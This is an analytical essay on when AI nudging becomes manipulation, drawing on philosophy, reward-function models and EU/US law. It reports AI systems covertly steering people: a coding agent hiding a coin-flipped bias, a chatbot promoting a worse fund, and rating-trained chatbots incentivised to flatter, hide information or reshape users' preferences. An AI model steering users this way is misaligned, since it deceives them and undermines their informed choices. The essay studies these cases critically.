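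Levy accepts that nudges can subvert autonomy, but he thinks they do so as lies do, by supplying bad reasons. In *Nudges to reason* (Levy, 2017), he answers Geoff Keeling, who had argued that even nudges meant to improve reasoning fail to respect autonomy. Levy replies that Keeling has shown at most that such nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances. If Levy is right, how quickly a person responds to a nudge matters less than whether the nudge is a reliable guide to what they have reason to do.

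### Three cases

Three examples from the experiments described earlier show how far these accounts diverge:

- The plate: an AI partner in a cooking game leaves a plate within a person's reach, and the person serves the soup that is ready, which earns a bonus.
- The blocked path: the AI stands between the person and the onions until they turn to the tomatoes, which earn more.
- The coin-flip argument: a coding agent argues honestly for a method of analysis that a coin flip selected, and the analyst doesn't know about the coin.

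Suppose that the cook wants a high score.

| What makes influence manipulative | The plate | The blocked path | The coin-flip argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses reasoning | Only if the cook reaches for it without thinking | No | No |
| It is hidden and exploits a weakness | No | No | Only if trusting a one-sided case is a weakness |
| It leads the person astray by the influencer's standards | No | No | Yes |
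| It is careless about revealing reasons | Yes | Yes | No |

Noggle's and Klenk's accounts give opposite answers in all three cases. The kitchen AI chose whatever raised its expected reward, regardless of whether its moves revealed any reasons to the cook, so it was careless in Klenk's sense. Noggle's account requires an influencer with standards, and the AI has only a reward to maximise, so the table uses the standards of the AI's designers. By those standards, the cook ended up doing the right thing. The plate also gave the cook the true and useful information that serving the soup had become quicker.

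The blocked path may be objectionable without being manipulative. The cook can see the obstacle and reasons correctly that the tomatoes are now easier to get. Any complaint would be about losing an option, so this case is closer to coercion. Klenk allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation, while Susser and colleagues treat the two as distinct.

The coin-flip argument is the hardest case. The researchers knew that neither option was clearly correct, yet the analysts heard the best case for only one. Noggle's standard for beliefs includes relevance, so an influencer can lead someone astray by leaving out relevant facts, even if everything they say is true. But under Klenk's definition, the agent isn't careless, because its instructions were to influence people by giving reasons. He specifies that the test concerns whether the method reveals reasons, not whether the influencer cares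 if the person has good reason to act.

Noggle's answer seems better here. An analyst who learned that the agent had chosen its recommendation by coin flip could fairly complain that it would have argued just as well for the other side and never said so. Levy's view supports the complaint if the analyst was deferring to the agent. A recommendation is evidence only if the adviser is more likely to recommend the better option, and an agent that flips a coin is equally likely to recommend either.

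For Susser and colleagues, the answer depends on what counts as a vulnerability. The coin was hidden, but almost anyone can be swayed by hearing only one side, and the agent wasn't exploiting a weakness it had found in a particular analyst.

### A definition that leaves the ethics open

Parmer defines a nudge as a feature of a situation that enables a person's disposition to decide by a heuristic, or rule of thumb. The person is nudged when something triggers that disposition, and performs a nudged action if the disposition then leads to a choice. The definition leaves open whether the process is rational, because defining nudges as tapping into irrational processes would make them look suspect before anyone had examined an example.

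A form with an option already selected lets people follow the rule "if you can't make an informed decision, do nothing". Someone who follows it because they know too little has been nudged, but they can still look up the facts and choose another option. On this definition, giving information isn't a nudge, so the farming agent's arguments wouldn't count. The plate would count if the cook's rule was to take the first job that seemed good enough.

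Parmer sets three conditions for responsible nudging. The rule of thumb should suit the situation, following it should involve the person's own view of what matters, and the person should be able to override it when they see reason to.

Parmer's example of a grocer shows that these conditions don't rule out manipulation. The grocer puts high-profit snacks at the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that seems good enough, which is a sensible way to shop, and they could stop shopping this way at any time. Their normal reasoning, combined with the layout, leads them to buy worse snacks.

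Being more rational in the ordinary sense would not help the grocer's customers, since they have no reason to suspect the layout. The same is true of the cook and the plate. Leaving the plate there seems harmless when the bonus benefits the cook, but if the bonus benefited only the AI's owner and the cook had something better to do, it would be the same trick as the grocer's. An observer who saw only the plate could not tell the two cases apart.

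### Is nudging unavoidable?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that an influence can be manipulative even when some influence is unavoidable. Some defenders of nudges disagree, because Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria director has to put the food somewhere, and a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. They conclude that making such choices deliberately isn't manipulative. The encyclopedia responds with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door to make the rival late, and he isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable.

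The story shows that an influence can be wrong even if some influence was inevitable, but Jones meant to harm his rival, so it doesn't show that deliberate influence is wrong in general. If a form must have a default, it is better to choose a good one than to leave it to chance. Sunstein's *The Ethics of Nudging* goes further, arguing that much nudging is ethically required, partly because it lets people save their limited time and attention for what matters most to them.

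The argument that nudging is unavoidable is much weaker for a system that nudges in real time, because such a system often doesn't have to intervene. A cafeteria has to put its food somewhere, but a phone doesn't have to send a message, and Tutor CoPilot gives suggestions only when the tutor asks for them.

The argument that every page must have some order is even weaker when the system targets a particular person. A shop's website must list its products in some order, but it doesn't need an order based on what this customer finds hard to resist. To produce one, the company has to collect data on the customer, predict their reactions and act on the prediction, and it could leave out any of these steps. The need for some order therefore doesn't justify personalising the page, though other reasons might, such as showing people products in their size.

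An adviser is a harder case, because any recommendation favours one option over others. But an adviser can also give the strongest argument for each option. One option must still come first, though this influences the decision much less than leaving the others out.

### Hypernudges

Hypernudges, Yeung's term for continuously updated nudges, can draw on a great deal of personal data. Nallur and colleagues describe how a phone could infer its owner's mood from what they type and combine this with records of their travel, shopping and health. A chatbot could also vary the speed of its replies to strengthen a bias. Nallur and colleagues worry that people can't withdraw consent from a system that makes these changes by itself.

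People are susceptible to different biases, so it is almost impossible to design a single nudge that works on everyone, as with advertising. That is a good reason not to fear a fixed nudge. But a hypernudge is designed to find out which nudge works on which person, so the differences among people protect them much less.

Another reply follows from Levy's argument. When a navigation app changes its route because of a traffic jam, the new recommendation gives the driver a better reason than the old one did, and a system that didn't update would serve the driver worse. Updating becomes a problem when the system serves a goal the driver doesn't care about, such as taking them past a sponsor's shop.

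The experiments so far also give little reason to treat personal profiles as the main danger. Google's algorithm learned which exercise messages to send but had a small effect on people's step counts. The farming agent had a large effect without any psychological profile of the analysts. These outcomes aren't directly comparable, but unlike a stock message, the agent could answer each analyst's doubts as they came up.

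Critics of government nudging also worry about power. As Schmidt explains in *The Power to Nudge*, they argue that nudges are less conspicuous than taxes or bans, and therefore harder for individuals and democracies to control. Hypernudges are even harder to control. Everyone can read the same tax law, but if each person sees a different screen, nobody can tell from their own what the system is doing to other people. To find out, outsiders would need records of what the system showed to whom, and why.

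### What would people have to be told?

Nallur and colleagues want nudging systems to be transparent to the people they nudge and to let them refuse without penalty. A system could disclose that a nudge exists, what it is for, or who benefits from it. Without disclosure, a person may not even notice that a nudge exists. *Models of Cognition and Their Applications in Behavioral Economics* describes restaurants that cut food waste by 20% with two nudges, a sign saying that several trips to the buffet were fine and plates that were 3 cm smaller. Any customer could read the sign, but someone who had never seen the old plates could hardly notice that the new ones were smaller.

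A useful disclosure tells people which way a nudge pushes them and why. Knowing only that the nudge exists may not help much. The grocer's customers can see where the snacks are, but not that their position was chosen for profit. Naming the sponsor may not be enough either, as with the investors who weren't told which provider the bank favoured. The analysts could see that the agent had a view, but they needed to know that a coin toss had decided which view it argued for.

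In the kitchen, a message such as "I left the plate here because you earn double for serving" would give the cook the missing reason and probably satisfy Klenk. Explaining the blocked path would help less, because the cook still couldn't get to the onions.

Explaining every nudge would interrupt someone who receives hundreds of them, so a designer might prefer to ask for consent once. Nallur and colleagues consider an electronic wallet that rounds up each payment and saves the difference. They ask whether a user who agreed at the start, perhaps only by accepting a default, can later withdraw, and how the user would know that withdrawing is possible.

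Designers may fear that a nudge will stop working once people know about it. If it did, that would be a sign of manipulation for Alan Strudler, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes describing manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Nallur and colleagues cite Zimmermann and Renaud's finding that making a nudge visible did not reduce its effect. If this holds for a given default setting, the setting doesn't depend on people's ignorance, and the designer has little excuse for hiding it.

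But a nudge that still works after an announcement isn't necessarily easy to resist. People might follow an announced default because they agree with it, because they take it as advice, or because changing it is too much trouble. They might also be like Zaire, who understands the advertisements and is influenced anyway. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Klenk quotes, finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that people can be manipulated without being deceived.

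Parmer wrote in 2023 that he knew of no direct test of whether people's own reasons can stop a nudge from working, and that the case against nudging would be much stronger if they couldn't. An experiment could ask people which option they prefer, then give them all a default and tell half of them its purpose. If knowing the purpose led people who preferred another option to reject the default, while undecided people still followed it, disclosure would have given people more control. If people who preferred another option followed the default equally often whether or not they were told its purpose, disclosure would have informed them without protecting them, much like the warnings in the autocomplete experiments.

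## By whose standards is a nudge good for a person?

Many people have no firm preference until they see the choice, which makes it hard to apply the usual test of whether a nudge is good for someone.

### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein say in *Nudge* that their proposals should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". This standard is supposed to stop designers from replacing a person's idea of a good life with their own. A satnav meets it easily, because the driver picks the destination and the device only calculates the route. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, calls this paternalism about means rather than ends.

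In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) objects that the phrase is ambiguous. It can refer to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. That meaning covers almost any nudge, but nobody can observe such choices, and people may have no settled preference behind their mistakes. Even a customer who reasons perfectly might take whichever comes first, the cake or the fruit. Sugden argues that, in practice, experts decide a diet is bad for people and infer that anyone who eats it must be making a mistake.

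The phrase can also refer to a judgement that people actually make, when they want to act differently and admit that they fail. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts that was spoiling his guests' appetite for dinner, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that the guests wanted this nudge but doubts that such cases are common. He imagines asking Jane, who is overweight and knows the dietary advice, why she keeps choosing cake. She might say that she can't resist it. Or she might say that she doesn't want to live to a great age, that she will change her diet in a few years, or that experts keep changing their minds. Even if these last reasons are poor, Jane isn't asking for help when she gives them.

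Sunstein replies that many nudges serve preferences people clearly have. In one of his examples, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but sometimes forgets, and he is glad that his doctor texts him reminders. Sunstein also thinks many people admit to problems with self-control. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had such a problem.

Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, answers that the survey question covered self-control issues of any size, in any part of life. It also opened with the statement that many people believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is about 0.1% of users in a week, or at most 6% in a year if nobody used it twice. The true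 share with a problem could be higher, since someone who can't stop gambling may not press the button either.

Sunstein concedes that the test can't always show which option is better for a person. For example, Mary is content with whichever health insurance plan she is enrolled in by default, cheap or comprehensive. Thomas agrees to an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing it, refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it, and approves of the result either way. In such cases, the designer has to look directly at people's welfare, which is hard to measure, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. But Sunstein thinks the test still rules out any option that people would dislike afterwards.

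Sugden doubts that a person's approval afterwards shows much about whether a nudge was good for them. Thomas approves while he sees the operation as his doctor described it. If he reads a website just before surgery that stresses the risks, he may wish he had chosen differently. This is a good objection, but it also suggests a better test, which is to ask people whether they approve after they have heard the best case for each option, rather than for only one, as in the farming study.

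### Which self should the system serve?

Mary had no preference before the nudge, but an influence can also replace an existing preference. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who likes talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings change his mind, and who now can't imagine why anyone would do it. His approval may not show that the warnings were good for him, since Sunstein also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother.

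Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to cover such changes. In an ordinary MDP, the reward function stays the same whatever the system does. In theirs, it depends on θ, which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how they value an outcome, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can change both the state s and θ:

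P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a).

The same evening can therefore be worth R_θ = 6 to someone now and 2 to the same person next month. A system's designer has to decide whose valuation counts before the system can maximise anything.

In an invented example, someone values an evening of reading at 6 and an evening of short videos at 4, so they read. An app can get them to watch videos for one evening. After that they value reading at 2 and videos at 9, and they keep watching. The table adds up the values over ten evenings.

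| Whose values count | Left alone, the person reads | Moved, the person watches videos | The system should |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 4 = 40 | leave them alone |
| The later self | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 9 = 90 | move them |
| Each self at the time | 10 × 6 = 60 | 4 + 9 × 9 = 85 | move them |

The later self is whoever the person has become by the end, so someone left alone still values reading at 6.

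Judging each evening by what the person wants at the time rewards the system for making people easier to please, even though it seems fair to let the person living through an evening judge it. Changing the reader's preferences lowers the score by 2 points on the first evening and raises it by 3 on every later one, so the total is higher from the second evening on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be reversed. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best possible average without it, this objective favours the change once the system plans far enough ahead. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks implicitly use this objective, since a click reflects what the person wants at that moment.

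No planning horizon removes every bad incentive. A shorter one would protect the reader, because an app that counted only tonight would choose the 6. But it would also encourage clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later.

Serving the later self is riskier still. By that standard, even a system that plans for only one evening should move the reader, because the reader will look back on that evening and value it at 9. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in chatbots trained on people's ratings of their replies. A better answer raises the rating, but so can flattery or hiding information.

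Serving the earlier self protects the reader, but it can trap people in values they would otherwise outgrow. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wants at the start might encourage unhealthy thinking that the patient would later have questioned. Serving the earlier self can also push people into a life they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he now values each step of that life at −10.

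The system could instead use the values a person would have developed without it. That avoids trapping them, but it also rules out helping them develop better values than they would have reached alone, which may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Or the designer could declare one set of values correct, but someone would still have to choose that set.

The totals alone can't show whether a nudge is good for the person. Suppose the person starts by valuing videos at 6 and reading at 4, and the app could change those values to 2 and 9. Every total in the table stays the same, but many people would now welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that the same mathematical influence can seem desirable when the story is different. Comparing 60 with 85 or 90 also assumes that both selves use the same scale. If the later self just gives higher scores to whatever they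 like best, the larger total doesn't necessarily mean a better life.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule. The system may act only if every set of values the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing:

expected total under R_θ with the system ≥ expected total under R_θ without it, for every reachable θ.

Moving the reader breaks this rule, because the earlier self loses 20 points. The rule guards against harm to any of the selves, but often permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all. It can also be unclear what inaction means, since a video app, for example, has to show something when a person opens it.

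Their model cannot directly represent what people want to want. Someone might wish they enjoyed reading more, or object to an app changing their tastes even if they would like the result. A system could ask about this before it starts nudging, but that would give the person's earlier preferences priority over their later ones.

### When the operator wants something else

All these objectives aim at some version of the person's good, but the operator of a video app may earn money from viewing whether or not the viewer benefits. Yu and Ho simulated a short-sighted person whose rewards were the same as the operator's, unrelated to them, or exactly opposite. Steering still worked when the aims differed, but generally needed a larger budget. For changes to the reward function, they tested budgets of up to 20 times the operator's best possible reward, compared with twice that reward in their earlier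 simulations with shared aims.

People have some protection because the operator has to offer a bonus large enough to outweigh what they already want. Getting the reader to watch videos takes a bonus of 2 each evening, or 20 over ten evenings. But Yu and Ho's model keeps the person's underlying tastes fixed. If one evening of videos changes those tastes, the operator has to offer the bonus only once, and the person then keeps watching without it.

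People who make mistakes may also get less protection. In the rest-or-work task, an operator who wanted people to rest would have to offer a bonus of 7 to someone who plans perfectly, while the short-sighted person would rest without one. Yu and Ho suggest limiting the changes a system may make, to protect people's welfare. Another approach is to help people stop making the mistake.

### Teaching the skill instead

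A boost builds a person's skill at making decisions instead of steering one decision. Hertwig and Ryall (2019), in *Nudge versus Boost*, discuss a patient whose symptoms could mean colon cancer or colitis, a less serious disease. The cause is cancer in 5% of patients with these symptoms, and a test identifies either disease correctly 90% of the time. If the test indicates cancer, the patient may think the chance of having it is 90%.

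Counting people gives the right answer. Of 1,000 such patients, 50 have cancer and 950 have colitis. The test indicates cancer for 45 of those with cancer and 95 of those with colitis. So only 45 of the 140 patients with this result, or 32%, have cancer. A system could nudge the patient towards one treatment, or it could teach them to count this way. Hertwig and Ryall report that the effects of such training persist, and the patient can use the method for other tests.

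Boosts partly avoid Sugden's objection. A designer who teaches a patient to interpret a test has to know what mistake people make, but not which treatment the patient would prefer.

In *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, Reijula and Hertwig (2020) propose teaching people how nudges work so that they can nudge themselves. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread can keep it in the fridge, so that they have to wait for it to soften. Someone who checks social media on impulse can make a news site their browser's home page, turn off notifications or set the screen to grey. People can even make some options unavailable to themselves.

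When people choose their own nudges, much of the worry about manipulation goes away, because they know how the nudge works and decide how hard it will be to undo. An AI system could still deliver the nudge. For example, someone who wants to read more could ask their phone to suggest a book whenever they open the video app after nine in the evening. If they had not asked for the suggestion, they would have reason to wonder whose interests it served.

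Self-nudging still leaves open whether the earlier or later self's standards should count. The reader's instruction gives their earlier self power over a later one, whose tastes may have changed for good reasons. Reijula and Hertwig acknowledge that too much self-control can make life rigid, but agree with the economist Thomas Schelling that too little is the more common problem. The phone could let the instruction expire after a month, so that the reader has to decide again.

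Self-nudging also depends on people wanting to change and making the effort. Jane probably wouldn't bother, since she doesn't think she has a problem. Reijula and Hertwig offer their examples as illustrations and have not tested them.

### Why a policymaker might preserve a bias

People who have learned to avoid a mistake are harder to steer by relying on that mistake. Hertwig and Ryall use this to explain why a policymaker might refuse to provide a boost even if it cost nothing. In their model, a person with a bias faces a long series of decisions, and each time the policymaker can do nothing, nudge or boost. A boost works immediately and permanently, but the nudge that relied on the bias then stops working. The policymaker and the person want the same thing in only some of the decisions.

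Suppose they agree on nine out of ten decisions. Each gains 1 point when the person makes the choice they favour and loses 1 otherwise.

| Policy | Policymaker's average | Person's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge every time | 1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Boost once | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 1 |

Hertwig and Ryall prove that if a policymaker and a person disagree on only one of two kinds of decision, and nudges work on both kinds, the policymaker never boosts, however rare the disagreements are. A boost would serve both of them just as well on a decision where they agree, but the policymaker would then lose the option of nudging the person when they disagree.

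A nudge can make a person's choices worse even if the policymaker isn't malicious. In one cafeteria example, a person left alone chooses the right meal for that day's exercise 90% of the time. When a policymaker lobbied by spinach growers nudges the person towards the low-calorie meal every day, that falls to 80%.

The result changes if nudges don't work on the decisions where the two agree, because only a boost can then improve those choices. If these decisions are at least as common and as important as the others, the policymaker boosts at the first opportunity. If they matter less, the policymaker boosts only if impatient enough, because the chances to nudge that boosting gives up lie in the future. Hertwig and Ryall suggest, loosely, that officials who fear losing the next election may therefore be more willing to boost.

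This argument is about incentives and offers no evidence that policymakers act on them. It also assumes that people never learn from their own mistakes and that a skilled person can't be nudged. If Levy is right that a default can work as a recommendation, a skilled person might still follow a good default. But the incentive could be stronger for a company that sells an AI assistant than for a government, because customers who learn to manage without the assistant may stop paying for it.

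### When learning is too slow or too costly

Real boosts take time and effort to learn, and someone has to teach them, whereas nudges require little of the people being nudged. If an hour-long lesson saves someone five minutes per decision by preventing a mistake, it takes 12 decisions to make up the hour. Someone who will face the choice only once is better off with a nudge, provided that its designer shares their aims.

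Thaler and Sunstein recommend nudges for rare, difficult decisions, such as choosing a college, which most students do only once. They also recommend them for decisions whose consequences appear late, such as eating a high-fat diet, which someone can do for years without any warning before a heart attack. *Nudges for people who think* (Szollosi, Wang-Ly and Newell, 2025) regards biases as misunderstandings that people can correct, but says that many rest on background knowledge that changes slowly, such as what people learned at school. A nudge could help people until they correct the misunderstanding.

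This case is weaker for much of the work that AI systems now assist. Alibaba's customer service workers, for example, handle similar problems repeatedly, so they have many chances to use what they learn. The case is stronger in an emergency, when there is no time to teach.

It also conflicts with Thaler and Sunstein's own test, that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden points out that Bill, the man with the high-fat diet, thinks he is eating sensibly, so a nudge towards less fat follows the experts' judgement rather than his own. The nudge might save his life, but Sugden wants its advocates to admit that it is paternalistic and defend it as such. People who can't see their own mistake may need a nudge most, yet the test gives the least support for nudging them. An AI system that nudged Bill could at least tell him whose advice it was following and why, which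 would also give him a chance to learn.

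## What do laws and AI developers' rules forbid?

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some kinds of manipulation by AI, so a company whose AI system steers people against their own interests could be breaking the law. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

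The EU amended Article 5 in 2026 but left its rules on manipulation unchanged. The Council of the European Union (2026) approved new bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026).

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) covers companies that sell, supply or use an AI system in the EU. To show a breach, an authority has to establish all of the following:

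- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- these techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, so that the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made
- they do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision
- the result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to

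The Act doesn't define the three kinds of technique, but the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* do. A technique can count as subliminal if the person is unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effect on their decision. Examples include images that flash past too quickly to see and misdirection, where a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, and can count even if people notice them. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

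Manipulation can be illegal even if nobody intended it. The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because using them gets it better ratings from people. A company whose exercise app learned to frighten people into walking could not defend itself just by saying that nobody had programmed it to. If the manipulation is incidental, however, the company is not breaking the law as long as it has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

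To make an informed decision, a person needs to know the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Few people who use an AI adviser know the last of these. Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but when manipulation is closely tailored, they can consider its effect on a particular person. Otherwise, a system that exploited a different weakness in each user might escape the ban because none of its techniques would work on the average person.

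These definitions are not final. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Two advisers under Article 5

The experiments with the fund chatbot and the coding agent would probably be legal, because the Act exempts AI systems developed and used only for scientific research. But suppose a bank gave its customers the chatbot that promoted the worse of two index funds, and a software company sold the coding agent with its undisclosed bias.

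| Condition | Fund chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Probably, since it presents the worse provider as the better one | Unclear, since its arguments are honest but one-sided |
| Different decision | Yes, far fewer investors chose the better provider | Yes, its lean changed many of the analysts' choices |
| Impaired ability to decide | Probably, though customers could work out the fees | Arguable, since analysts could ask for the other side but didn't know about the lean |
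| Significant harm | No, the loss was about 6 pence | None shown, since both options were defensible |

Whether the Act forbids the chatbot depends on how much customers lose, so the same script could be illegal for pensions but legal for small sums. On large payments, the percentage fees in the experiment would leave a customer of the worse provider with about 6% less. Someone who would have retired with €200,000 would lose about €12,000. The Act gives no figure for significant harm, but losing that much from a pension has a good chance of qualifying.

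Even if the stakes were higher, it would be unclear whether the agent's technique is banned. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, in which a system is open about its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information. The agent gave accurate information but hid its objective. A prosecutor could call this misdirection, since the agent's argument for one method drew attention away from the other. The company could reply that a good argument engages the analyst's judgement rather than impairing it. The Commission also wants the ban interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, which favours the company.

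Some covert steering is clearly legal. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may feel stress and discomfort, but the Commission considers significant harm unlikely and thinks the long-term benefits outweigh the discomfort. The chatbot would still be manipulating people according to several philosophical accounts. The Act targets harmful manipulation, so it can't be used to determine whether a harmless nudge wrongs someone.

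### Exploiting a vulnerability

A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority still has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but does not have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban rests on the assumption that these people are already less able to protect themselves.

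Several of the Commission's examples resemble the reward schemes described earlier. An AI toy breaks the rule if it gives children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. The same applies to a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to keep them playing compulsively, if this is likely to harm them seriously. The ban also covers a system that targets advertisements for predatory loans at adults in poor postcodes who are desperate for money.

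Most weaknesses that a real-time system could learn about are not on the list. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. Present bias is just as common, so a shop that identified the most impatient adults and timed its offers accordingly would probably not be exploiting a vulnerability in this sense. The shop could still break the general ban on manipulation, which has no such list.

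Authorities have had little time to apply these rules. In February 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had yet announced any action under Article 5. It says enforcement began in August 2025, but a 2026 European Commission report says that the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026 and that countries were still choosing their authorities. Responsibility will often be divided among several regulators. Under a law proposed in Ireland, for example, the central bank would handle banned practices in the financial services it regulates, and the employment regulator would handle some of those in the workplace.

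### Laws with a lower threshold

Consumer law can apply to the fund chatbot even if each customer loses only 6 pence. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm. A practice only has to be likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase. The European Commission notes that even accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a way that distorts the decision. The Court of Justice has also accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, so a company can't assume that its customers reason perfectly.

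The directive wouldn't help the analysts, because it protects only consumers and they used the coding agent at work. This is a serious gap, since much real-time nudging happens on the job. The AI Act covers workers too, but only if the harm is significant.

The EU's Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, often called dark patterns (Article 25). A marketplace that hid the button for refusing an offer could break this rule. The rule probably doesn't cover a bank's own chatbot, because a bank that advises its own customers isn't an online platform. In July 2025 the Commission opened a public consultation on a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation more generally.

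In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The fund chatbot would be easier to challenge as deceptive, because the FTC would not need to show that the combined losses were substantial.

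Unlike Article 5, these American rules have led to large penalties for steering people through design. Epic Games, maker of the video game *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of using confusing buttons that led players to buy things by accident. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Both cases concerned screens and buttons, which investigators can inspect, but an AI adviser that words its arguments differently for each customer would be harder to investigate.

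### What developers ask of their own models

AI developers' rules on how their models may influence people forbid some things that the law allows. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, forbids them from steering users to pursue the models' own agenda. This includes concealing relevant facts and emphasising some viewpoints while leaving out others. A one-sided case can therefore break the rule even if every sentence in it is true and it harms nobody.

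Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how the company's Claude models should think and act. It lets them change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making sound arguments. They may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude may not use it to manipulate users against their interests, for instance by creating false urgency.

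Both documents provide a clearer case against the coding agent than Article 5 does. The constitution, like the Model Spec, treats selective emphasis as a possible way to mislead. But the agent, itself a Claude model, was following its own developer's instructions. A rule against a model having its own agenda is also easier to state than a rule about the agendas of paying customers. A shop can legitimately want its assistant to recommend its own products, and its customers expect that, but they don't expect an assistant that seems neutral to have been instructed to favour one option.

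AI developers' rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, and a user can't fine the company for breaking them. They have one advantage over the law, which is that a developer can train and test a model against them before anyone is harmed.

### From a rule to a message

Designers of nudges have to decide what words such as "autonomy" and "deceptive" mean for actual messages. In 2017 the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards, began a project to help with this. The project, P7008, concerns "ethically driven nudging" by robots and other autonomous systems. Its description includes hidden suggestions and manipulations among nudges, so a feature can be a nudge in this sense and still be unacceptable.

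*Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) is more concrete. It considers a chatbot that helps stroke patients recover at home, and pairs six acceptable nudges with manipulative versions, paraphrased in the table.

| What the designer should do | Nudge | Manipulative version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the choice open | Asks whether the patient wants to do their hand exercises now or later | Warns that recovery will fail unless they start now |
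| Explain the purpose | Says the exercises are due under the patient's rehabilitation plan | Tells the patient to do them, without a reason |
| Tell the truth | Says that today's questionnaire will help to track recovery | Invents a figure, that 90% of similar patients never skip their exercises |
| Keep claims in proportion | Says that medication supports recovery | Promises that medication will prevent another stroke |
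| Avoid exploiting weakness | Offers a shorter session if the patient is tired | Says that skipping exercises means failing their family |
| Follow the patient's goals | Mentions their goal of walking daily and asks whether they want to go now | Orders them to walk 10,000 steps a day |

Each pair affects how the software must be designed. The chatbot needs access to the rehabilitation plan to explain why an exercise is due, and it has to ask for and store the patient's goals in order to follow them. A designer can prevent invented statistics by restricting the chatbot to figures from an approved list, but this restriction is harder to guarantee if a language model writes each message freely.

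Some of the manipulative versions that Marsfeldt and colleagues label as leading to exclusion under the AI Act may be legal. An unexplained instruction to do hand exercises is unlikely to cause significant harm, and the Commission's example of the stop-smoking chatbot suggests it would be legal. The promise about medication is much riskier, because a patient who believes it might ignore the signs of a second stroke. The message about failing one's family could also be illegal if it caused serious distress, especially since many stroke survivors have a disability. The six principles are best read as a standard for good design that is stricter than the law.

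Marsfeldt and colleagues point out that a chatbot following only fixed if-then rules doesn't count as AI under the Act. A company could therefore use such a chatbot to send the message about failing one's family without breaking Article 5, although consumer law might still apply.

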